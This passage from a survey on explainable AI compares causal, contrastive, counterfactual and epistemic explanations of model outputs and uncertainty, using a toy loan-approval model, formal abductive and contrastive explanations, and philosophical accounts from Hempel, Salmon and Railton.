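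The loan model is simple enough to search by hand. Reducing the refused applicant's time in the job from one year to zero raises the probability of "refuse" from 66.5% to 84.4%. Lowering the income by $10,000, or raising the debt by the same amount, raises it only to 70.5%. The year in the job is therefore the main reason for the uncertainty, because it gives "refer" some support. Knowing this is useful to a manager, but the change would be bad advice for the applicant because it makes refusal more likely. CLUE has an optional penalty for changing the prediction, but Antorán and colleagues left it out of their main experiments. Without it, a CLUE can lead to a more certain version of the same output or to a different output.

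A user study tested whether CLUE helps people predict when a model will be uncertain. Participants saw one uncertain case and one similar but certain case, then judged whether the model would be certain about a third. When CLUE generated the certain case, they were right 82.2% of the time, compared with 62.2% when other people chose it, 61.7% when it was chosen at random, and 52.8% when it came from a method that takes one step in the direction that reduces uncertainty fastest. The differences are large, but each version had only ten participants, all graduate students in machine learning. The task measured whether participants could predict the model's uncertainty, not whether they relied on its outputs more wisely.

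*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara et al., 2023) uses attribution instead. It starts with an example where one feature sets the average outcome and another sets how widely outcomes vary around it. Ordinary Shapley values attribute the prediction entirely to the first feature, although the second determines how far to trust it. The paper therefore replaces the expected score in the Shapley formula with the expected entropy, so the attributions add up to the difference between the entropy for the case being explained and the average entropy.

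The calculation for the refused applicant uses the same invented records as before, which cover two kinds of applicant. It draws values for the unknown features from all applicants, as the interventional method does.

| Known about this applicant | Expected entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 |
| Income only | 1.33 |
| Debt only | 1.20 |
| Income and debt | 1.20 |

Averaging over both orders attributes 0.27 bits to income and 0.13 bits to debt. Debt received all of the attribution for the refuse score, but income contributes more to the uncertainty.

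Time in the job receives zero attribution here because everyone in the records has the same value, although it mattered most in the counterfactual search. Both results are correct. The attribution compares this applicant with the others in the records, while the counterfactual search changes the applicant's own figures. The question "Which feature makes the output uncertain?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the comparison.

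Watson and colleagues added noise to one feature in each of four data sets, and the method gave that feature a large attribution. In a film review, it traced uncertainty about the verdict to the sentence "This is not Great Cinema but I was most entertained".

A third approach measures how explanations vary across an ensemble. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2024) computes an ordinary attribution for each member and then the covariance of these attributions. If an applicant's income contributes strongly towards refusal in one member and against refusal in another, income is a source of the disagreement.

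### How reliable uncertainty attributions are

Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, tested Bley and colleagues' approach with several attribution methods on wine ratings and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They first checked whether repeated runs on the same wine ranked its features in the same order. Three methods that trace the output back through the network had rank correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. SHAP's was about 0.01 and LIME's about 0.12, so their rankings were barely repeatable. Both estimate attributions by random sampling, which violates the approach's assumptions, and Schiller and colleagues included them to see whether the tests would detect the problem. The low correlations therefore count only against using SHAP and LIME with this approach.

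They also gave one feature of a wine an extreme value and checked whether that feature moved up the ranking of sources of uncertainty. It moved up with the three repeatable methods but down with SHAP and LIME. On MNIST, they inverted the colours of random patches, and the altered patches moved down on average with every method tested. This result is hard to interpret because a strange patch need not be what makes the output uncertain. A second test of the same property gave results almost unrelated to those of the first.

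*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) uses a simpler method, which reconstructs a patient's features and treats the error for each one as that feature's contribution to the uncertainty. This can point a doctor to unusual values, but a patient whose illness is hard to predict may have no unusual values.

When a model returns several related predictions, a feature can change how they depend on one another without changing the uncertainty of any one of them, as Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026) show in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*. Explaining each prediction separately gives such a feature a score of zero. They extended Watson and colleagues' method to cover these effects and applied it to a forecast of bicycle rentals in eight two-hour blocks. On one weekend day, the temperature at 6 a.m. reduced the uncertainty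 of the whole forecast but strengthened the dependence between blocks. Someone planning how many bicycles to supply would want to know both, since strong dependence means a busy morning makes a busy afternoon more likely.

They then compared two models that forecast electricity use about equally well. Dependence between time steps accounted for a much larger share of the attributions for Chronos, a general-purpose forecasting model, than of those for DeepAR. But two ways of estimating this share for Chronos gave substantially different results, so the exact size of the effect is unclear.

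### Whether a confidence score is an explanation

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, argue that uncertainty can itself be an explanation. For example, high epistemic uncertainty indicates that the model has had too little training on similar cases. They also propose withholding other explanations when epistemic uncertainty is high, because those would describe a part of the model that is based on very little data.

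The opposing view is that confidence is just another output. The loan model computes 66.5% from the same three scores as "refuse", so "Why 66.5%?" is as reasonable a question as "Why refuse?". CLUE and the method of Watson and colleagues are both designed to explain uncertainty. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) holds that the uncertainty should be explained before the prediction. Antorán and colleagues note that an uncertain prediction may depend heavily on accidents of training, such as the network's starting weights, which is a reason to be cautious about explaining it at all.

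Hempel's distinction resolves much of this disagreement. A confidence score doesn't show what produced the output "refuse", but someone asking for grounds for believing the output doesn't need to know that.

However, the percentage is a good reason only if the record supports it. Zhu and colleagues' proposal has a similar weakness. Users can learn about gaps in the training data from an estimate of epistemic uncertainty only if the estimate tracks those gaps, and Young's results show that ensemble disagreement may not track them.

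Well-supported confidence in an output does not settle whether the lender should act on it. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that decisions with moral consequences need further justification, which must come from robust human processes around the model. If one in three of the model's refusals is wrong, the manager has reason to expect that an officer would refuse this applicant, but the applicant can still reasonably ask for an officer to look at the case.

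## How the four kinds are logically related

Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant, "If you had been in your job for three years instead of one, the model would have returned 'refer' rather than 'refuse'." This explanation is counterfactual, because it describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. It is also contrastive, because it names "refer" as the foil, and causal, because it is true only if the short time in the job helped to produce the refusal. It can also be epistemic. If a manager suspects that two years of employment are missing from the form, the explanation gives the manager a reason to doubt the output.

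### Four names, four criteria

An explanation can belong to several kinds because each name classifies by something different:

- **Causal** refers to the relation that the explanation cites, which holds between the output and whatever produced it.
- **Contrastive** refers to the form of the question, "Why this rather than that?"
- **Counterfactual** refers to the form of the answer, "If this had been different, the output would have been different."
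- **Epistemic** refers to the purpose, which is to help someone decide how far to believe the output.

An explanation can therefore be both causal and contrastive, or only one of the two, just as a book can be both a biography and a paperback. "The debt brought the refuse score to 3" is causal but not contrastive, because it doesn't explain why the output was "refuse" rather than "refer". "Officers refused 66 of the last 100 applicants with this probability" is only epistemic. The remaining question is when an explanation of one kind must also be an explanation of another.

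### Labels that change from paper to paper

Researchers do not agree on what the names mean. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), whose *REASONX* presents a tool for explaining decision trees, call an input with a different output a "contrastive explanation". They know that most of the field would say "counterfactual", but they avoid the word because statisticians use it for a related but different idea. They also credit Wachter and colleagues with bringing contrastive explanations into XAI, although Wachter and colleagues called them counterfactual.

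Zhu and colleagues define both contrastive and counterfactual explanations under the heading "Counterfactual explanations". They define a contrastive explanation as the minimal changes that would alter a decision and a counterfactual explanation as the nearest case in the training data with a different label, so only the counterfactual has to be a real case.

The label "causal" is also used inconsistently. *Modelling GDPR-Compliant Explanations for Trustworthy AI* (Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani, 2021) lists contrastive explanations among the non-causal ones and describes them as counterfactual explanations of events. It then reports a proposal to use counterfactuals to provide causal explanations under European data protection law. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (Saeed and Omlin, 2021), a review of 58 papers on the field's open problems, puts causal explanations under one heading and contrastive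 and counterfactual explanations together under another. It also reports complaints that researchers use several names for one concept and the same name for several concepts.

These differences matter when choosing a method. In work that uses formal logic, a "contrastive explanation" usually has no named foil. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) frames the question as why the input did not get a different class, so any other class will do. An applicant who wants to know why the output was not "approve" could therefore get a contrastive explanation that shows how to get "refer".

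### Whether every explanation comes down to causes

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that the different kinds of explanation share one underlying structure, while pluralists think that the differences between them are basic. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, defends pluralism with a different set of four types:

- Diagnostic explanations identify the mechanisms that led to a particular output.
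- Expectation explanations describe how a model behaves in general.
- Explication explanations make an output understandable to a particular person.
- Role explanations justify using a model for a given job in society.

Yao argues that none of these kinds of explanation can replace the others, even though some depend on others. We can explain what a computer program does without describing how electrons move in the processor, although those movements carry out the program. A plane's flight recorder can show what went wrong on board, but an accident report also has to cover maintenance, crew procedures and regulation. Yao would class most existing XAI methods, including Shapley values, as diagnostic tools and have people stop presenting their results as complete explanations.

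The opposing view is that an explanation always cites a causal difference, meaning a cause of what happened that was missing from the alternative. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) holds that explanations are always contrastive, even when nobody mentions a foil. Miller's work on structural causal models gives the view a formal basis. In an early version, *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), he defines contrastive causes in terms of Halpern and Pearl's actual causes. He then substitutes contrastive causes for ordinary ones in their definition of explanation, leaving the rest of it unchanged. Counterfactual explanations also fit this view easily, because they report the result of intervening on the model's inputs.

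Yao's own argument partly supports the reductionist. All four of Yao's types rest on the idea that causes are points where we can intervene, and they differ in where the intervention takes place. A reductionist can accept this and say there is one kind of explanation with four kinds of target.

The reduction seems right for causal, contrastive and counterfactual explanations of a model, provided that someone supplies the foil. It fails for epistemic explanations. The record of officers' past decisions supports today's output but isn't a cause of it, whichever foil we choose. Pluralism also remains correct about standards. Yao notes that we can judge whether an explanation is accurate separately from whether anyone understands it, and these remain separate tests even when explanations share a causal structure.

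### What guarantees an output and what can change it

Formal logic makes some of these relations exact. Let κ be a classifier, v the actual input and c its output. An abductive explanation (AXp) is a set of features A whose actual values guarantee the output:

∀x: if x has the same values as v for every feature in A, then κ(x) = c

A formal contrastive explanation (CXp) is a set of features B that can change the output if they alone may vary:

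∃x: x has the same values as v for every feature outside B, and κ(x) ≠ c

The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is at least one". The condition for an AXp must therefore hold for every input that shares certain values with the actual one, while the condition for a CXp needs only one example. Both sets must also be minimal, so that removing any feature would make the condition false.

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses a classifier with three yes-or-no features, which returns 1 when (x₁ and x₂) or x₃ is true. We can read it as a lender's rule that approves applicants who have both a steady job and low debt, or who have a guarantor, and refuses everyone else. The input (1, 0, 0) is then an applicant with a steady job, high debt and no guarantor, whom the lender refuses.

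The only AXp is {2, 3}. An applicant with high debt and no guarantor is refused, with or without a steady job. Neither feature is enough alone, because a guarantor would lead to approval despite the high debt, and so would low debt with the steady job despite the missing guarantor. The CXps are {2} and {3}, since changing either feature alone leads to approval.

Abductive explanations (AXps) and contrastive explanations (CXps) determine each other. Each AXp is a minimal hitting set of the CXps, which means that it shares at least one feature with every CXp and would no longer do so if any feature were removed. Likewise, each CXp is a minimal hitting set of the AXps. Here the CXps are {2} and {3}, so the AXp is {2, 3}.

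Every AXp shares at least one feature with every CXp. Otherwise, we could hold the whole AXp fixed and change the output by varying the CXp, although the AXp is supposed to guarantee that output. Conversely, any set that shares a feature with every CXp guarantees the output, because the features outside the set cannot include a complete CXp, and so varying them never changes the output. A program that has found all the explanations of one type can use this duality to compute all those of the other.

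AXps and CXps can differ sharply from a list of causes. For the refused applicant in the main loan model, the CXps are {income} and {time in the job}, because raising either far enough changes the output. Changing the debt alone does not change the output if ties go to "refuse". The only AXp is therefore {income, time in the job}. Debt appears in neither type of explanation, although it received all of the attribution for the refuse score and counted as an actual cause of the refusal when the causal model included the scores.

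AXps can leave out a whole feature, but they cannot replace a feature's value with a broader one. An example from Stephen Yablo, which McDonnell (2023) borrows in *The Philosophy of X in XAI*, shows why this limitation matters. Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at only red patches, pecks at a scarlet one. "Because it was scarlet" is a poor explanation, since it suggests that she would have ignored a crimson patch. "Because it was coloured" is also poor, since it suggests that she would have pecked at a blue one. The best answer is "because it was red". Similarly, an applicant can learn from an AXp that an income of $30,000 and one year in the job guarantee refusal, but not that an income of $20,000 would have led to the same result.

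### Counterfactuals that state what must stay the same

Like most counterfactual explanations, a CXp may stop working if another feature changes. At (1, 0, 0), an applicant who pays off the debt but loses the steady job is refused again.

One remedy is to apply the theory of closest possible worlds directly. Ignatiev and colleagues build on a logical account by Xinghan Liu and Emiliano Lorini, in which distance is the number of features that differ. A closest-world explanation lists every nearest input with a different output. For (1, 0, 0), there are two, which together give the statement "If the debt had been low or there had been a guarantor, the lender would have approved." But the number of nearest inputs can grow exponentially with the number of features, and can be infinite when features are continuous.

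Ignatiev and colleagues therefore propose conjunctive counterfactual explanations (CFXps), which have three parts:

- **Changed features:** the features to change, which form a CXp.
- **Witness:** an actual example of a changed input with a different output, which supplies the new values.
- **Support:** features that have to keep their present values.

All other features can vary without undoing the change. For the refused applicant, one CFXp is "With low debt, and provided that you still have a steady job, you will get approval with or without a guarantor." Another is "With a guarantor, you will get approval whatever your job and debt." The second needs no support because a guarantor is enough for approval.

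To compute a CFXp, a program first finds a CXp and its witness. It then finds an AXp for the witness that contains all the changed features, which Ignatiev and colleagues prove always exists. The other features in that AXp are the support. In the example, lowering the debt gives the witness (1, 1, 0), whose AXp is {1, 2}. Feature 2 is the change, so feature 1 is the support. The counterfactual therefore combines a contrastive explanation of the actual output with an abductive explanation of the alternative output.

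This covers the applicant in the main loan model who gets a better-paid job and loses the year of employment. For an income of $55,000, the support contains both debt and time in the job, so the explanation would include a warning to keep both as they are. For an income of $65,000, it contains only debt, so the applicant can safely change jobs. A larger change gives a broader guarantee, and Ignatiev and colleagues likewise suggest choosing a witness well away from the point where the output changes, because this often leaves fewer features in the support.

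The tests covered 3,755 predictions from 21 public data sets and used ensembles of decision trees and small neural networks. With the trees, the method found a CFXp for every prediction and took 2.1 seconds on average. Listing all the closest worlds took more than the five-minute limit for 428 predictions, or about 11%. Where the listing finished, the median number of closest worlds was 19 and the highest was 17,697.

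Ignatiev and colleagues also compared CFXps with three methods that return a single changed input. In 80 to 100% of cases, depending on the method and the type of model, CFXps changed no more features than these methods did. Part of this advantage comes from counting changed features. The method of Wachter and colleagues changed about 20 features on average, against two for CFXps, but it is designed to keep the total size of the changes small, not their number.

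A more informative test computed an AXp for each input suggested by other methods. For 22.6% of the predictions made by tree ensembles, the AXp left out at least one of the changes suggested by DiCE, a popular tool for generating counterfactuals. The values in the AXp guaranteed the new output without the omitted changes, so a person who followed the advice would have made those changes unnecessarily.

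The breadth of the guarantee depended heavily on the model. On average, 58% of features could vary freely with tree ensembles, but only 22% could with neural networks, even after the program had looked for better witnesses. About one in eight of the guarantees for neural networks covered a single input. These networks had at most 1,121 parameters, while large language models have billions. The method needs a solver that can prove statements about every possible input, so the experiments give little reason to expect it to work for models that large.

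### When two causes are each enough

Suppose an applicant to the lender that uses the three yes-or-no features has a steady job, low debt and a guarantor. The input is (1, 1, 1), and the lender approves.

| Input | Output | AXps | CXps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 (refuse) | {2, 3} | {2} and {3} |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 (approve) | {3} and {1, 2} | {1, 3} and {2, 3} |

The guarantor is enough for approval, so {3} is an AXp. But removing only the guarantor doesn't change the decision, because the steady job and low debt together are also enough. To get a refusal, we have to remove the guarantor and either the job or the low debt. "The lender approved because there was a guarantor" therefore seems true, while "without a guarantor, the lender would have refused" is false.

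Halpern and Pearl's definitions differ on whether the guarantor is a cause. The guarantor is a cause under the original definition and its first revision, because the guarantor would make the difference if the applicant had no steady job. The steady job and the low debt are also causes under these two versions, because each would make the difference if there were no guarantor.

Under Halpern's modified definition, which lets other variables be held fixed only at their actual values, the guarantor is part of a cause, not a cause by itself. The causes are two pairs: the guarantor with the steady job, and the guarantor with the low debt.

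These pairs are exactly the CXps. If a causal model contains only the features and the output, and no feature influences another, both definitions describe a minimal set of features that can change the output while the rest keep their actual values. The definitions can differ once the causal model includes intermediate steps, which is why the debt in the main loan model could be a cause without belonging to any CXp.

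The definitions disagree partly over how to use the word "cause". Halpern proves that every part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both earlier ones. According to *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023), he has also suggested calling the whole set a complete cause and each part a cause. With this terminology, all the definitions count the guarantor as a cause of the approval.

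Adding detail about the mechanism can also turn part of a cause into a whole cause. Halpern shows this for a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match could have started alone. We can do the same here by adding a variable for "approved on job and debt without a guarantor". The applicant was not approved that way, so we may hold the variable fixed at false. Removing the guarantor then prevents approval, which makes the guarantor a cause by itself. This result seems reasonable if we care how the lender reached its decision, but not if we only want to know whether the applicant needed the guarantor.

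Cases like this can conceal discrimination. McDonnell describes a system that refuses a loan and gives a short employment contract as the reason, although it would have refused anyway because of the applicant's ethnicity. If either alone is enough for refusal, then {contract} and {ethnicity} are both AXps, and a lender can report the harmless one without saying anything false. The only CXp is {contract, ethnicity}. McDonnell recommends asking why the system refused rather than accepted, because "the contract was too short" does not adequately answer that question if a longer contract would not have led to acceptance. An auditor looking for discrimination should therefore ask for a CXp or for all the AXps, since a single AXp may be the one the lender prefers to show.

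### From explaining an output to believing it

Hempel related two of the kinds by claiming that an adequate explanation also gives grounds for belief. He argued that information can't show us why an event occurred if it gives us no good reason to think that the event occurred. AXps fit this claim well. The lender's rule and the presence of a guarantor together entail approval, so anyone who knows both has a conclusive reason to believe that the lender approved.

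Rare outcomes are harder to reconcile with the view that an explanation shows why an outcome was to be expected. The philosopher Michael Scriven argued that syphilis explains a patient's paresis because nothing else causes it. But most people with syphilis never develop paresis, so knowing about the syphilis beforehand would have led us to predict that this patient would not. Hempel replied that syphilis alone does not adequately explain paresis, just as buying a ticket does not explain winning a lottery, even though each is necessary for the outcome.

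Hempel could say what some explanations were missing. Strong ultraviolet radiation gives some people skin cancer but leaves most unharmed. A full explanation of one patient's cancer would add that the patient was especially sensitive to radiation, and together these facts would have made the cancer predictable. Often the only evidence of the sensitivity is the cancer itself. Hempel called such explanations self-evidencing. He held that they are not circular, because someone who asks why the patient has cancer already accepts that the patient has it, though they would be circular as proof of the cancer. So even where Hempel's claim holds, it shows only that an explanation could support belief in the event if we had independent evidence for the facts it cites.

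This reply does not work when there is no missing fact. An atom may decay during a period in which decay was very unlikely, and according to physics it has no hidden sensitivity that would complete the explanation. Peter Railton, whose argument Salmon reports, pointed out that Hempel had joined two requirements that can conflict. An explanation had to bring an event under a law and show that the event was to be expected. The law of radioactive decay covers the atom's decay without showing that it was to be expected. Salmon found both requirements in Hempel's essay, one near the beginning and the other at the end.

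Railton's position is more convincing, and machine learning provides ordinary examples. If the main loan model drew its output at random, as language models often do, it would return "approve" for the refused applicant 9% of the time. The three scores and the rule for drawing an output would then be the whole explanation, yet someone who knew them in advance would have expected "refuse". Hempel's claim therefore holds for models that always give the same output for the same input, and for the likely outputs of random models, but not for their unlikely outputs.

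The converse is more clearly false, because evidence can support a belief without explaining why it is true, as in Salmon's example of a newspaper account of an accident. A falling barometer is a good reason to expect a storm, but it doesn't cause the storm. A drop in air pressure causes both. Hempel accepted this point, and gave the example of experiments showing that a chemical inhibits the growth of cancer cells without showing why.

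Hempel was less sure about predictions that follow from a law. Small white spots in the mouth, called Koplik spots, appear before the other symptoms of measles, so a doctor can predict a fever from them, but they do not explain the fever. Hempel suggested that "Koplik spots are always followed by measles" might not be a real law, because injecting a little of the virus into the cheek might produce the spots without the illness. He was in effect proposing a test by intervention, which considers what would happen if someone produced the spots artificially. Such a test separates causes from mere signs better than the demand for a law does.

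The barometer also shows why the cause of a model's output need not be a reason to believe the output. Suppose a model predicts storms from a barometer reading. A low reading causes the output "storm", and it is a good reason to believe that a storm is coming, even though it does not cause the storm. Now suppose someone has bent the needle so that the barometer always reads low. The low reading still causes the output "storm", but it is no longer a reason to expect a storm. The causal explanation of the output is the same in both cases, so it cannot be what justifies believing the output in the first case. That depends on whether the barometer responds to air pressure, which is a fact about the world outside the model.

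Adversarial perturbations, the tiny changes that mislead image classifiers, are a similar case. The altered pixels cause the label, which a researcher can prove by restoring the original pixels, but they are no reason to believe that the label is right. High confidence does not make a label reliable either. Saeed and Omlin note that models have recognised objects with high confidence in images that look meaningless to people.

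Causal explanations can still affect what we should believe, mostly by giving us reasons for doubt. If a classifier has been right 95% of the time, its record is a good reason to accept a new label. If we then learn that tampered pixels produced the label, we lose that reason, because the record comes from untampered pictures.

### Which kind implies which

The table applies to a single model output. "Yes" means that an explanation of the type on the left is also an explanation of the type in the middle whenever the stated condition holds.

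| An explanation that is | is also | Under what conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Counterfactual | Yes, if changing the cause alone would have changed the output. This fails when another cause was also enough. |
| Counterfactual | Causal | Yes, as a claim about the model, if none of the changes is superfluous. As a claim about the world, it also needs a correct causal model of the world. |
| Causal | Contrastive | Yes, if the cause favours the fact over the foil. Debt does not favour "refuse" over "refer". |
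| Contrastive | Causal | Yes, if the difference it cites helped to produce the fact, as Lipton and Miller require. |
| Counterfactual | Contrastive | Yes, if the changed output is the foil that the person has in mind. |
| Contrastive | Counterfactual | Yes, if changing what it cites is enough to produce the foil. More time in the job narrows the gap between "refuse" and "approve", but never leads to "approve" by itself. |
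| Causal | Epistemic, about what the model returned | Yes, if the causes it cites guarantee the output or make it probable, and there is independent evidence for them. |
| Causal | Epistemic, about whether the output is true | Only with evidence that outputs with such causes are usually right, or usually wrong. |
| Contrastive or counterfactual | Epistemic, about whether the output is true | Only with further evidence, such as a record showing that outputs this close to changing are often wrong. |
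| Epistemic | Causal, contrastive or counterfactual | Not in general. A good record supports an output without citing a cause, a foil or a change. |

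## Methods that give several kinds of explanation at once

When an explanation is of several kinds at once, readers can easily mistake one kind for another. The risk is greatest with methods that combine kinds by design, because they use a single chart or sentence to answer two or three questions. Attributions identify causes, but always relative to a point of comparison, which charts often omit. Some counterfactuals describe what would change the model's confidence rather than its output, and some methods give a margin of error for each cause they list.

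### The comparison hidden in an attribution

A feature's contribution is always a difference from a baseline. We can explain why the loan model returned "refuse" rather than "approve" by dividing the gap between the two scores, D − I − T + 4, among the features. The gap is 2 for the refused applicant. For someone with an income of $50,000, a debt of $10,000 and three years in the job, it is 1 − 5 − 3 + 4 = −3, so the model approves. With that person as the baseline, the difference to explain is 5. The refused applicant's lower income adds 2, the higher debt adds 1 and the shorter time in the job adds 2.

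Other baselines give other answers:

| Baseline | Gap at the baseline | Income | Debt | Years in the job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I = 5, D = 1, T = 3 | −3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| I = 3, D = 0, T = 3 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Average of the invented records (I = 4.5, D = 1, T = 1) | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |

Income ranks joint first in the first row and is irrelevant in the second, although the applicant, model, output and foil are the same in both. Because the gap is a simple sum, Shapley values would give the same numbers, so a better attribution formula would not remove the disagreement. SHAP usually starts from the average, but no one in these records earns the average income of $45,000.

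All three rows are correct. The contribution of 0 for income means only that the refused applicant earns as much as the baseline applicant. Income still matters, because an income just above $50,000 would bring approval.

The foil determines which scores we compare, and we separately choose a baseline, which is the input we compare with. If the foil is "refer", the gap is 2 − T, and time in the job gets the whole contribution of 2 with either of the first two baselines. If the baseline is the average of the records, there is nothing to divide up, because everyone in the records has one year in the job.

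Rathi (2019), in *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP*, tried to derive contrastive and counterfactual explanations from the same SHAP attributions. The method answers "Why P, not Q?" by listing the features that counted towards P and then those that counted against Q. To find counterfactuals, it replaces only the values of the features that counted against Q with values from similar training cases, and keeps the results that the model classifies as Q. For one iris flower, the answer cited petal width as evidence for the actual species and petal length as evidence against the alternative. The counterfactuals increased the petal length from 1.4 to between 3 and 4 centimetres.

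Joining the reasons for an output to the reasons against the foil does not always produce a contrast. With "refer" as the foil and the first baseline in the table, the answer would cite both debt, which counted towards "refuse", and the short time in the job, which counted against "refer". But debt raises both scores equally, so it does not explain why the output was "refuse" rather than "refer". Attributing the difference between the two scores avoids this problem.

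The choice of baseline also affects the counterfactual step. Suppose the applicant asks about "approve". With the first baseline, both income and time in the job count against approval, and the search can succeed by changing both. With the second, only time in the job counts against approval, so the search can change only that. It fails because more time in the job never leads to approval on its own.

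### Counterfactuals about confidence

A counterfactual can change a model's confidence in an output without changing the output itself. *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for answering questions such as why a model is 70% confident that an employee will resign, instead of 40% or less. The question is contrastive because it compares the actual confidence with a lower one, the foil, and the method answers it with a counterfactual about the model's epistemic state.

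The method looks for the input x′ that minimises

d(x, x′) + |U(x′) − τ|

where d is the scaled distance that Wachter and colleagues use, U(x′) is the model's confidence for the changed input and τ is the confidence that the user asks about. There are two constraints. U(x′) must lie beyond τ in the direction that the user asked about, and the output must stay the same. CLUE, which also searches for changes in uncertainty, does not impose the second constraint.

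In the loan model, half a year more in the job is enough to make a clear difference. With T = 1.5 instead of 1, the scores are 3, 2.5 and 1.5, and

P(refuse) = e³ / (e³ + e²·⁵ + e¹·⁵) = 20.086 / 36.750 = 54.7%

The probability of "refuse" falls from 66.5% to 54.7%, but the output is still "refuse". Most of the lost probability goes to "refer", which rises from 24.5% to 33.1%, while "approve" rises only from 9.0% to 12.2%. An applicant could easily take the fall in "refuse" for progress towards a loan.

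The word "confidence" can mislead too. Le and colleagues use it for the margin between the two highest probabilities, not for the probability P of the output. With two possible outputs, this margin equals |2P − 1|, a formula given in an earlier version of the paper, *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2022). In one of their examples, a model predicts with a confidence of 57.8% that a service worker earns less than $50,000. Had the person been a manager, the confidence would have been 30.1%. That margin corresponds to a probability of 65% for the same output, though many readers would take it to mean that the other output had become more likely.

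Le and colleagues tested two displays with 180 online participants, 90 for a model that predicted income and 90 for one that predicted whether employees would leave. A third of each group saw a table of counterfactual examples, a third saw a graph of confidence against one feature, and a third saw no explanation. Participants then picked which of three people the model would be most confident about. For both models, both displays led to better understanding and higher trust than no explanation. The table and the graph did not differ significantly in understanding. People trusted the graph more than the table and were more satisfied with it for the income model, but not for the employee model.

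Doing better than no explanation was easy, because the control group had no information about the confidence it was asked to predict. The written comments are more useful, and show that some participants treated the examples in the table as cases to match instead of points on a trend. One had seen that the model was most confident that an employee would leave at a daily rate of 400, so they chose 247 over 200 and 201 because it was closest to 400, although a lower rate meant higher confidence. Readers of the graph made this mistake less often, but many would not extend a line beyond the values shown.

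Higher trust is no benefit if the model is wrong. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* reports a study of five medical experts who classified blood cells. Even when shown uncertainty scores, the experts agreed with the model in 12 of 30 responses where it was wrong. Explanations of the uncertainty lowered their confidence in wrong outputs with high uncertainty scores and raised it in correct outputs with low scores. These results are tentative because the sample was so small.

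Ordinary counterfactual explanations seldom include the model's confidence in the new output. At an income just over $50,000, the refused applicant would get "approve", but with a probability of only about 42%. At $60,000, the probability would be 66.5%. *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (2021) looks for counterfactuals that the model classifies with high confidence. It proves that maximising the probability of the target output also minimises the entropy of the prediction, so the search needs no separate term for uncertainty. These counterfactuals require a larger change to the input, in this case an extra $10,000 of income.

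### Calibrated Explanations

Löfström, Löfström and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrated Explanations*, put an interval on the probability of the output and another on each feature's contribution. Their method starts from a calibration set, which consists of past cases with known outcomes that the model did not train on. For a model that predicts only whether an officer will refuse, it works like this:

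1. Add the new applicant to the calibration set as if the officer had not refused. Fit a rising step function that converts the model's scores into observed rates of refusal, and read off the applicant's probability, p₀.
2. Repeat this as if the officer had refused, which gives p₁.
3. Report the interval from p₀ to p₁.

If the step function groups the applicant with nine past applicants, of whom officers refused six, then p₀ is 6/10 and p₁ is 7/10, so the interval runs from 60% to 70%. With 99 similar applicants and 66 refusals, it would run from 66% to 67%. Unlike a single figure such as 66.5%, the interval shows by its width how much evidence there is. When a single figure is needed, the method uses p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁), which gives 0.7 / 1.1 = 63.6% for the wider interval.

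To weigh a feature, the method changes only that feature, recalculates the probability and subtracts the result from p, which is 63.6% for this applicant. Suppose a longer time in the job would give a probability interval of 20% to 30%, with a single estimate of 27.3%. The short time in the job then has a weight of about 36 percentage points, with bounds of 33.6 (63.6 − 30) and 43.6 (63.6 − 20). These bounds leave out the uncertainty in p itself, because the calculation keeps p fixed.

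In one example, the method gave a patient about a 60% probability of diabetes. A high glucose level contributed 11 points towards the diagnosis. The interval for blood pressure was wide enough to include no effect, which gives a doctor reason not to base an explanation on that feature. An ordinary bar chart would have shown a small bar for blood pressure without this uncertainty.

The same calculations also supply counterfactuals, but in a looser sense than usual. Löfström and colleagues count any change in the probability as an alternative outcome, even if the output stays the same, so someone who expects a counterfactual to give a different output could misread half the chart. When a model has more than two outputs, the foil is also less specific, because the method contrasts the most probable output with all the others combined (Löfström, Yapicioglu and colleagues, 2024, *Fast Calibrated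 Explanations*). For the loan model, this would merge "refer" and "approve" into "not refuse".

*Ensured* (Löfström, Löfström and Hallberg Szabadvary, 2024) extends the method to search for changes that make the interval narrower. Such a change can show where the model has more evidence, but it does not make the present output better supported, because the narrower interval belongs to a hypothetical applicant.

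### Causes of an image label, with a confidence threshold

For an image classifier the features are pixels, and researchers usually test their effect by hiding some of them behind a fixed masking value. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, define several kinds of pixel set in this way:

- **Sufficient:** a minimal set that keeps the original label when all the other pixels are hidden.
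- **Necessary:** a minimal set whose removal changes the label.
- **Complete:** a minimal set that does both.
- **δ-confident:** a set that also keeps the model's confidence at or above δ times its confidence in the whole image.

One photograph shows why the threshold helps. A network labelled it "washbasin" with 60% confidence. A small set of pixels was sufficient for that label, but with only 4% confidence. If δ were 0.5, the set would have to reach 30%. A complete set reached 75.7%, more than the whole photograph, and hiding it changed the label to "toilet seat". To match the original 60% exactly, Kelly and Chockler needed 82% of the image, including pixels that lowered the model's confidence.

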